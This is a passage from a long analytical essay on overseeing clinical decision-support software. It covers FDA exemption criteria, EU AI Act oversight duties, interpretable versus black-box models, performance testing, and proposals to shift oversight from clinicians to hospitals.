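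Until this year, the FDA had discussed time pressure mainly under the third criterion, as if urgent advice were not a recommendation. According to the National Law Review, the January 6 version removed most of that language and added time pressure to the discussion of the fourth criterion. The Review noted that one reference remained under the third and thought it might be an oversight. The January 29 version corrected it. The new placement makes more sense because urgency takes away the clinician's chance to review the advice.

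But the exclusion also shows a difficulty with having clinicians review every recommendation. Reviewing sepsis and deterioration alerts would be especially valuable because they are frequent and often wrong, but the regulator holds that clinicians can't be expected to do so in time. A hospital would have to either delay urgent treatment for a full review or rely on some other safeguard for its most urgent alerts.

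### Repeated measurements

Software that uses longitudinal data has a further problem with the first criterion. The FDA interprets "pattern" as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal or from a signal acquisition system. Single measurements at separate visits, such as routine vital signs, generally don't count as a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, and gives examples instead of a cutoff.

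| What the software does | Status | The FDA's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Uses age and average daily steps to list follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease | Can be exempt | Shows the patient's steps beside those of similar patients and flags gaps in the data |
| Interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic blood panel and suggests several options for intravenous fluids | Can be exempt if the clinician can review the basis | Offers options based on laboratory results |
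| Uses the medical record and latest mammography report to list follow-up options | Device in the FDA's example | Does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the key variables |
| Predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure | Device | Gives a specific output and supports urgent decisions |
| Detects sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm | Device | Gives a specific output and supports urgent decisions |
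| Uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of deterioration | Device | Analyses a pattern, gives a specific output and supports urgent decisions |
| Estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin tests over 24 hours | Device | Analyses a pattern and gives a specific diagnostic output |

The step-count and mammography tools both list follow-up options for non-urgent decisions, but they differ in what the clinician can see. The step-count tool shows the patient's age, average steps and measurement dates, and explains in plain language how the algorithm compares the patient's averages over time with those of people of similar age, disease severity and background. It also warns about missing days or unusually variable readings. A doctor who knows that the patient spent a week in bed with a sprained ankle can see at once why the average dropped.

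The mammography tool has more supporting data, with 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and a summary of performance based on later cancer detection. Its labelling identifies the purpose, users and patients. Despite the large dataset and good summary score, it doesn't qualify for the exemption because the clinician can't tell which parts of the record it used or which variables drove the recommendation. She also has no details of how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, or whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate. A developer could try to supply the key variables with a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the calculation, but it's unclear whether that would help the clinician.

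The line between isolated and repeated measurements is harder to find. The FDA says readers can assume an example meets every criterion unless told otherwise. The heart-failure tool uses daily readings from a wearable device and fails only on other grounds, so daily readings aren't a pattern, though hourly readings are. Troponin and the metabolic panel are both laboratory blood tests, but the FDA treats a series of troponin tests within a day as a pattern and daily metabolic panel results as ordinary medical information. Frequency seems to matter more than the type of test. Vancomycin levels fall between these two examples because a hospital may measure them twice in one day and then not again for several days.

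### How the criteria might apply to a personal threshold

The FDA gives no example of a personal threshold, so any answer is an interpretation of the text, not the agency's position. Suppose a laboratory uses parametric empirical Bayes to calculate each woman's CA-125 limit from her annual tests.

The program would probably pass the first criterion. Although "repeated measurements" could literally include a series of annual blood tests, these tests are a year apart, and the FDA accepts software that uses daily metabolic panels or a woman's earlier mammogram results. A program that sets a personal threshold for a marker doctors measure every few hours probably wouldn't pass.

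Under the second criterion, the FDA generally treats a device's results as medical information when the clinician uses them in line with the device's required labelling. A developer would have to check whether the CA-125 test's labelling covers how the program uses the result. A test labelled for monitoring known cancer, for instance, would not automatically be suitable input for screening healthy women.

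Whether the software meets the third criterion depends largely on how its report is worded. "Suspected ovarian cancer" looks like a specific diagnostic output, which fails the criterion. A report that gives the woman's current limit and suggests a repeat blood test or a scan for the doctor to consider looks more like a recommendation. The FDA also accepts some software that flags results outside a range the laboratory or clinician has set in advance. It's debatable whether the woman's limit counts as set in advance, because the rule for calculating it is fixed but the limit changes after every test.

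Annual screening leaves plenty of time for review, so meeting the fourth criterion depends on what the laboratory discloses. It could print the woman's earlier results, the population mean, the two variances and z, and say which women the population values came from. As in the step-count example, the doctor would see a patient's own history beside data from comparable people, and could also recalculate the limit.

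ROCA might pass the fourth criterion too. Its developer could explain that the algorithm compares a healthy model with a cancer model, describe the women in the data and publish the trial results. The doctor would understand roughly why a rising series of measurements raised the risk but couldn't reproduce the figure. Both methods could therefore meet the criterion, although a doctor can check only one of them with a calculator.

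Clinicians need to be told when a threshold changes, even if they already have a general description of the algorithm. When the UK trial lowered ROCA's cutoffs in April 2005, the advice to some women changed, but a general description would have remained accurate. The FDA suggests that clinicians should see how the software applied its logic to the patient, which on a natural reading would include the cutoff in use that day.

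### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, such as hospitals, who use it. It sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI-based medical devices.

Providers have to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could affect that accuracy, the arrangements for human oversight, and any changes the provider planned in advance. Qualifiers such as "where applicable" and "when appropriate" apply to other items, including the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, its performance in particular groups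 of people, and details of its training data. The instructions go to the hospital, so a nurse who receives an alert may never see them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of this requirement. But a nurse who knows that people over-rely on alerts may still have nothing to check a particular alert against.

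Article 14 requires case-by-case verification only for certain remote biometric systems. At least two competent people normally have to verify and confirm an identification separately before the deployer acts on it. The article has no equivalent rule for a diagnosis or a dose. It requires that someone be able to override a medical recommendation, but it doesn't require anyone to check how the software derived it.

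The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. Because the hospital can organise its own staff, a pharmacist or a central team could oversee the system instead of the doctor who receives the recommendation.

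Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for annual screening. The woman in the UK trial whose clinicians returned her to annual screening with a calculated risk of 1 in 4 was diagnosed eight months later. Under a six-month policy, the records of that calculation could have been deleted before anyone investigated her case.

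These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the high-risk rules. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, to high-risk systems under the product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices in Europe, points out that the laws on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics remain in the part of that annex where the AI Act's requirements apply directly.

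If a system is already on the market by the 2028 date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A hospital could therefore run a sepsis model bought in 2027 for years before these articles covered it.

The content of the rules could also change before then. The July regulation allows the Commission to limit requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law gives equivalent or better protection, and the Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify those cases. This power does not extend to Article 26, so hospitals' duties are less exposed to it than developers' duties. Separately, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Redacción Médica's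 *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the European Parliament would vote on the revision of device law in December.

### Models that a clinician can read

Neither legal system prescribes a type of model. A developer who wants clinicians to follow the whole calculation, not just a description of it, can use an interpretable model. The simplest kind is a point score. CURB-65, which doctors use to judge the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, a respiratory rate of at least 30 breaths a minute, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A confused 70-year-old breathing 32 times a minute, with normal urea and blood pressure, scores 3. If the software displays 4, the doctor can find the mistake in seconds.

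Point scores are crude, though. Someone aged 64 gets nothing for age and someone aged 65 gets a full point. A generalized additive model replaces these steps with a curve for each variable and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = starting value + f₁(age) + f₂(respiratory rate) + f₃(blood urea) + …

Each f is a curve that the developer can print. Adding on this scale multiplies the odds, so a respiratory rate of 32 that contributes 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of death, whatever the patient's age. A doctor can read each contribution from its curve and see which mattered most. Some versions add terms for pairs of variables, which the developer can show as coloured grids. Nobody would add up dozens of contributions by hand during a ward round, but a doctor can inspect every part of the sum.

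Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that post hoc explanations can't be completely faithful to the original model, because an explanation that was would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right for most patients may be wrong for the one the doctor is treating, and the doctor has no way of knowing.

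Rudin also disputes that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When data are structured and carefully prepared, with meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. The ovarian screening results fit this claim, since parametric empirical Bayes performed about as well as ROCA. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. In some cases the complex model is better, but identifying them requires a serious attempt to build a simple one.

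### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

The most persuasive evidence for readable models comes from a mistake that ordinary accuracy testing would probably have missed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another method, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

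In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors considered pneumonia dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate. A program that used this pattern to decide who could safely go home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the patients with asthma would also have received intensive care and mostly survived. The predictions could be accurate and well calibrated for patients treated in the usual way, yet dangerous as treatment advice. The researchers chose not to use the neural network on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They had found the asthma pattern only because the other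 method's rules were readable.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalized additive model with pair terms on records of about 14,000 patients with pneumonia. It too treated asthma as protective, but experts could see the term and correct it. If the model subtracted 0.7 (an invented figure) from the log-odds of death for asthma, it would halve the odds and lower a 10% risk to about 5%. An expert can set the term to zero, or to a positive value if other evidence supports one, without changing the rest of the model. Deleting asthma from the data before training is less reliable, because the model could learn part of the same effect from related variables, such as other lung disease.

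Here, the additive model distinguished patients who died from those who survived about as well as a random forest, a much less readable method that combines many decision trees. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the additive model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with about 85% for the random forest.

The asthma case supports letting experts inspect a model more strongly than it supports having clinicians review each recommendation at the bedside. The people who found the asthma rule were developing the system and had time to examine the whole model. An emergency doctor might also have caught the rule if the screen had listed asthma among the reasons for sending a patient home, but she might equally have accepted a low risk estimate that seemed plausible for other reasons.

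The asthma term was also unusually easy to spot because it pointed in the wrong direction. If intensive treatment had only halved the apparent danger of some other condition, the model would still have shown that condition as harmful, and an expert could have read the curve carefully without suspecting that it was too shallow.

### What a readable formula leaves out of view

Some assumptions are even harder to check by reading the model. An additive model's starting value partly reflects how often patients died in the hospitals that supplied the data. At another hospital with better care, similar patients might have half the odds of dying. The model would then give a patient whose risk is really about 5% a stated risk of 10%, even if every curve in it were correct. A doctor could follow the whole calculation and agree with each step, but she would need outcome data from her own hospital to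 discover that the starting value was too high.

CURB-65 has the same limitation. Lim and colleagues, who published the score in 2003, derived and tested it on 1,068 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Among those with three points, 17% died within 30 days. Any doctor can add up the points, but she can't tell from the total whether the 17% figure is right for her patients now.

A threshold depends on both facts and a judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting. A doctor can confirm that a threshold of z = 2.326 flags 1% of healthy women at each test, but whether 1% is sensible depends on what happens to those women and how many cancers a stricter or looser threshold would miss.

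The within-person variance is even harder to judge. In the CA-125 example, changing it from 0.04 to 0.09 canceled the flag, yet a doctor could check the formula with either value and find no error.

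## The case for testing performance instead of explaining outputs

A laboratory could find out which variance works better by running the CA-125 rule with each one on stored results from thousands of women, then counting the cancers caught and the false alarms. It could do this without explaining why any particular woman was flagged. Several philosophers, doctors and legal scholars think clinicians should base their trust in a system on tests like this. In their view, requiring an explanation for each output adds little safety and may reduce accuracy.

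### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to defend medical software that nobody can explain. Ratti and Zuchowski later reconstructed his argument in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*

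London notes that doctors only partly understand the causes of many diseases, so they often rely on a pattern without knowing why it holds, and they can't fully describe how they reach their own judgements. Plausible theories have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, good test results justify trust better than an explanation does, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to follow would harm the patients whose disease it misses.

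London doesn't think an accurate program is fit for every use. Regulators should restrict each system to tasks someone has tested it on, and hospitals should keep auditing it after deployment.

On this view, the pneumonia model that rated asthma as lowering risk was correct about who would die under the usual care. It would have been dangerous only if used to decide which patients could safely do without that care, and nobody had tested it for that. London is right about what went wrong, but the researchers noticed the problem only because they could read a rule.

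The argument also depends on the opaque model being more accurate. Where a readable formula performs equally well, as parametric empirical Bayes did against ROCA, choosing the formula does not disadvantage patients.

### Trusting a process that is usually right

People trust their eyesight because it is usually right, even if they don't know how the retina works. Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this idea to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argue that if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in trusting the dose it gives.

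Staff then need evidence that the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma say it can come from tests against known solutions and real data, checks that a result isn't an artefact of how the model was built, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

They also argue that explanations alone don't let doctors verify a program's output. Suppose a hospital uses a program to classify skin images for cancer, and adds a second program that draws a heatmap of the areas that led to the classifier's answer. The doctor can't follow the heatmap program's calculation either, so she has to trust that the heatmap describes the classifier correctly. A third program to explain the second would have the same problem.

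This is a good reason not to treat a heatmap as proof, but it doesn't apply to CURB-65, where the explanation is the calculation itself. Durán and Jongsma answer those who want readable models by arguing that giving up complex ones might defeat the purpose of using AI. That depends on how much accuracy the complexity adds.

Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is not entirely clear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that the pair say trust doesn't require transparency, but elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma replied to their critics that their approach is a genuine alternative to transparency and that their list of evidence is open to additions.

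Even when a prediction is trustworthy, doctors still have to decide what to do. If a program predicts an increased risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to stay involved in the decision. At a minimum, they expect a doctor to understand the input data and their quality, and to judge whether the output is reasonable.

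### Explanations that only approximate

A post hoc explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that developers fit to the black box's predictions rather than to patient outcomes. This model may match those predictions only for cases similar to the one being explained. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), call the result "ersatz understanding" because doctors feel they understand the black box better when they have learned about an imitation of it.

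They add that a tiny change to an image can produce a very different explanation, and that an investigator who relies on an approximate explanation of an error may look for its cause in the wrong place. Users may also turn a simple explanation into a persuasive story and become overconfident. Testing that claim requires experiments with clinicians.

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes three neural networks that researchers trained to grade dementia from brain scans. Each was right more than 82% of the time, but a common explanation method produced maps that highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. All the explanations may still be correct, because the networks may have used different regions. But a doctor who saw only one of the maps could easily mistake it for a finding about the disease.

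Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar argument in 2021, in a passage quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022). They call for rigorous validation in as many different populations as possible instead of explanations of individual outputs. They note that doctors know from numerous randomised trials that acetaminophen (paracetamol) is safe and effective, although scientists still disagree about how it works. They see no reason to treat AI differently from other medical interventions, for which such trials are considered the best evidence.

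Rudin makes much the same criticism of post hoc explanations, but concludes that developers should build readable models. Babic and colleagues accept that little is lost by avoiding complex models when the data are structured and a simple model performs about as well. When fairness is at stake, as in deciding who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they prefer a readable model even if it is somewhat less accurate. The two sides disagree mainly about cases where the complex model is clearly better, which Babic and colleagues expect to be common with medical images and genetic data.

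Babic and colleagues compare using a clinical decision support model to prescribing a drug. A physician may know nothing about the trials behind a drug but still trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts have examined it. That trust is reasonable only if someone has done the testing.

### What would count as proof

The easiest evidence to collect comes from past records. Developers run the program on patients whose data weren't used to build it and whose outcomes are already known. They check its discrimination (how well it ranks patients by risk) and its calibration (how closely the stated risks match how often the outcome occurred). It needs to pass both tests because halving every stated risk would leave the ranking unchanged but make every figure wrong. If the program passes, a doctor who sees a risk of 10% knows that this figure was about right, on average, for the patients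 in those records who received it. She doesn't know whether it is right at her own hospital, or whether acting on it would help.

Testing at other hospitals addresses the first of those doubts. But the share of correct alerts from Epic's updated sepsis model varied twofold across four health systems, and a nurse in a fifth system could not assume that the share at her hospital fell within that range.

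Past records are also tidier than live ones, in which laboratory results may arrive late and nurses may enter a temperature hours after taking it. A hospital can account for this by running the program on current patients and hiding the output from staff, as researchers did in the Boston area. Since nobody sees the scores, they can't change treatment and so can't affect the outcomes they are supposed to predict. If a ward logs 200 hidden alerts and sepsis follows 8 of them within eight hours, its nurses can expect about 1 alert in 25 to be right. They still won't know which alerts will be right, or what they would have done differently if they had seen the hidden ones.

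Only a trial in which clinicians see the output can show how they respond to it. Hildt describes a program that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than the human dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial with live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who did not. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt suggests that the lack of explanations may have made the dispatchers hesitate, and also mentions poor training and the many false alerts. If the lack of explanations was the cause, even a very accurate program would have to explain its alerts to be useful.

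A trial can also measure the wrong outcome. The Copenhagen trial measured recognition of cardiac arrests rather than survival. The ovarian screening trial followed women long enough to count deaths and found no significant reduction in them, although screening led to earlier diagnoses.

Véliz and colleagues argue that randomised trials are the only way to discover that an algorithm is causing overtreatment. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have become dangerous, the patient recovers and the case looks like a success. Researchers can detect the harm only by comparing a group of patients treated with the algorithm to a group treated without it.

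Even an excellent trial gives little evidence about whether a single recommendation is right. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients die without the program and 800 of 10,000 die with it. The totals would be the same whether the program saved 200 people and harmed nobody, or saved 500 and caused 300 deaths through unnecessary treatment. A hospital would be right to adopt the program in either case, but a doctor could still be right to reject its advice for a particular patient.

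### How much of this proof exists

Very few authorised AI devices have public evidence on patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They looked for trial registrations in the agency's device summaries and for publications in PubMed, a database of medical research.

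| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication linked to the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

The number in the last row reflects what researchers set out to measure, not how many devices made patients healthier. Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, and industry sponsored 32 of them.

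The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the search could miss unregistered studies, companies' unpublished work and trials that the FDA's summaries don't mention. The review also made no comparison with devices that don't use AI, so the gap may not be specific to AI. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026), a September news report on the review, adds that the findings do not show the other AI devices to be unsafe or ineffective.

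Evidence of accuracy is much more common than evidence of benefit. Hayes (2025) reports on a study of 903 AI devices, 505 of which had a clinical performance study available when the FDA cleared them. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) later analysed 903 authorised devices and found that recalls were more likely when information about supporting clinical studies was missing. Missing studies may not be the cause, since companies that document their studies well may also be more careful in other ways.

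None of these figures describes clinical decision support as a whole. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices in the 2026 review, and software exempt from device rules would not appear on the FDA's list. A hospital that wants outcome evidence for a dosing program or a deterioration score has to look for it product by product.

Abulibdeh and colleagues would require developers to test on varied past data before clearance, run a live study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then run an outcome trial of at least 2,000. Two thousand patients is probably too few. If a program cut deaths from 10% to 8%, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in three. A trial would need about 6,400 patients in total to detect the difference four times in five. The developer may replace the software before a trial of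 that size finishes.

### A tablet stays the same

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism is constant, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. This difference weakens the comparison with drugs, because an aspirin tablet bought today contains the same active compound as one tested decades ago.

How much this matters depends on what changes. A personal threshold moves at every visit, but the rule that sets it stays fixed, so a trial can test the rule much as it would test a drug dosed by body weight. Resetting the threshold keeps the score the same but changes which patients receive treatment, which is more like giving the old drug at a new dose. Refitting changes the model's parameters, so the earlier trial evaluated a model that the hospital no longer uses.

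A program can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has correctly learned to suspect severe cancer in people living near a toxic factory. If the factory later shuts down and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overestimate how serious those people's cancers are. Drugs can lose effectiveness in a similar way. Many staphylococci now resist penicillin, even though its composition hasn't changed.

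London shows that drugs and machine learning share features, such as opacity and a reliance on observed associations. Ratti and Zuchowski also point out that these similarities don't imply that randomised trials will work for software, because medicine learned that trials work for drugs through long experience. They therefore treat the comparison as a source of methods to try.

Supporters of testing can reply that developers should label every version and test again after each significant change. Retesting is in one respect easier for software than for drugs, because a hospital can run a new version on thousands of stored records overnight. But this repeats only the easiest kind of test, which measures whether the predictions are still accurate, not whether patients still benefit.

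### Patients like this one

Retesting does not settle what a probability means for an individual patient. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* discusses what a doctor could mean by telling a patient that he has a 10% chance of a stroke in the next five years. The figure comes from a group of other people, and the patient belongs to many groups with different stroke rates. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these groups the reference-class problem.

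Suppose a program gives 1,000 people a 10% risk, and 100 of them go on to have a stroke. Its calibration at that level is perfect. The same 1,000 people (invented figures) could still look like this:

| Group | People | Strokes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone given a 10% risk | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| People with kidney disease | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| People under 50 | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| People under 50 with kidney disease | 3 | 1 | Too few to say |

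The program's 10% estimate could be far too low or far too high for a 45-year-old man with kidney disease. The group most like him in these records has only three people, too few for any test to show whether the estimate is accurate for him.

Reliabilists face the problem of saying which cases a program must be reliable on. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman notes that an AI system can be reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs. He proposes judging it on inputs similar to the one at hand. That is sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as similar, and a doctor can hardly do that without knowing which inputs the program uses.

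Those who agree with London can fairly answer that everyone faces this problem. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk from experience also generalises from other patients, and nobody can check which ones. The participants in drug trials often differ from the patients who later take the drug. CURB-65's scoring rules are fully visible, but its death rates come from particular hospitals at a particular time.

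Developers can also use multicalibration, which adjusts a model until its stated risks match the observed rates in many overlapping groups at once, such as people with kidney disease and people under 50, rather than only on average. Disagreements between models can help reveal errors. If one model gives 400 patients a 10% risk of stroke and another gives the same patients 25%, they predict 40 and 100 strokes, and the actual count will show that at least one is wrong. This works only for large groups, because chance can distort the count in small ones. Among 20 patients whose true risk is 10%, there would be no strokes about one time in eight.

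Few developers publish even simple comparisons between groups. In the review by Abulibdeh and colleagues, only 9 of the 34 trials reported any. Five compared results by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity.

Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes a voluntary tool that would compare each patient's scan with a device's training and test images before the doctor relies on the device's output. If the tool warned that a scan was unusual, the doctor would have a reason to distrust the output but no better estimate to replace it. The tool would also miss any difference that doesn't show in the image, such as the extra care that protected pneumonia patients with asthma.

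## The case for moving oversight away from the individual clinician

A doctor who learns that her patient is unlike the people in the training data still has to decide what to do, usually with other patients waiting. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, her patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure him, and she may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

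Critics of relying on individual clinicians for oversight make two proposals. The first is that hospitals, developers and regulators should do most of the checking, while clinicians still make the decisions. The second is that some systems should act without a clinician reviewing each case. A hospital could take over most of the checking without ever letting software start a treatment by itself.

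### Asking too much of one reader

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to keep AI safe, and suggest ways to design systems that support it. The problem arises whether the software is wrong often or rarely. A nurse whose sepsis alerts are right 1 time in 25 has good reason to start dismissing them. If a dosing program makes one serious error in 200 recommendations (an invented rate), a pharmacist who reviews ten a day will meet an error about once in 20 working days, and to catch it she has to read the other 199 just as carefully.

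W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks most clinicians lack the time and expertise to catch a medical AI system's errors, adjust for the particular situation and notice bias. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument. American oversight has a central layer, in which the FDA and national medical organisations set rules, and a local layer, in which hospitals test systems on their own patients. Both layers rely on the clinician to do this work as the last check.

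Clinicians can adjust for the situation far more easily than they can notice bias. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment. A radiologist at another hospital would have seen some wrong answers, but no single X-ray would have shown their common cause.

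While clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give them clear, limited roles, with training and continued monitoring. For vancomycin, a hospital might ask the pharmacist to confirm the patient's weight, dose times and draw times, and to report any case where the model fits the patient's blood levels badly. Someone else would judge whether the population model suits the hospital's patients.

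Some harms are invisible to any single reviewer, however careful. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, quotes a *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues. They argue that AI can amplify inequities on a very large scale, that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning its outputs, and that oversight built around one neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

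The viewpoint draws on social theory, but arithmetic also supports the point about single reviewers. Suppose a sepsis score misses 40% of cases overall and 60% among elderly women who don't speak the hospital's main language (invented figures). A doctor who treats five such women with sepsis in a year would expect the score to miss three instead of two, and she couldn't distinguish that from bad luck. A group of hospitals with 300 such patients would expect 180 missed cases instead of 120, a difference far too large to be chance.

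The hospitals would find it only if they recorded age, sex and language and compared the groups. Price notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that communities should govern these tools, with the authority to suspend harmful ones, and that liability should move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The only thing they ask of clinicians is to treat AI as one input among several in their deliberations.

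### Regulating the hospital

Most of this literature covers medical AI in general. Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*, write specifically about risk scores and alerts that run inside electronic health records. They begin with an inconsistency. The FDA had classed one sepsis detector, AWARE, as a device of moderate to high risk, while hundreds of American hospitals were using an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model without FDA clearance. When independent researchers tested that version in 2021, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. (The FDA's January 2026 guidance lists sepsis alarms as devices.)

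Zhang and colleagues also point to a change in who chooses the tool. A doctor who uses a published score such as CURB-65 decides that it suits her patient, whereas a score built into the electronic health record runs on every patient because the hospital and its vendor switched it on. It seems fair that whoever makes that decision should have to show that it was a good one.

They therefore propose regulating the organisation instead of each algorithm. A regulator would check that a hospital has:

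- computer systems that are stable and hold data of adequate quality;
- a working relationship with its suppliers, so that safety problems get a quick response;
- a quality system that covers each model from data preparation through validation to later updates;
- published summaries of its data, its models' performance and any safety incidents or near misses;
- staff with the training and range of expertise to use and monitor the software.

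Checking how hospitals test changes suits adaptive systems better than one-off approval does. A hospital may reset a threshold in March and refit the model in June. No regulator could assess every such change at every site, but it could check whether the hospital tests each change before it reaches patients.

However, many hospitals would be unable to provide this oversight. Zhang and colleagues warn that smaller providers serving disadvantaged patients could be left behind, because the necessary data systems and expertise are mostly found in well-funded academic networks. They suggest that hospitals pool data and expertise. Price sees a similar weakness in local oversight today, because hospitals without support staff hand the work back to their clinicians. The FDA and its European and British counterparts have also not traditionally regulated hospitals, so doing so might require a new agency.

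### Four conditions for a useful check

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a 2026 commentary in which Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen list four requirements for oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The table applies these requirements to a pharmacist, a nurse and a hospital team in typical arrangements, though hospitals will differ.

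| Condition | Pharmacist checking a vancomycin dose | Nurse receiving a sepsis alert | Hospital team monitoring the sepsis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Inputs and general method | Often only the score | Results and outcomes for thousands of patients |
| Time | Usually until the next dose | Minutes | Weeks |
| Authority | Can recommend a different dose | Depends on the hospital's protocol | Depends on the hospital's management |
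| Ability to intervene | Can ask for another blood level | Can examine the patient and call a doctor | Can change the cutoff or switch the model off |

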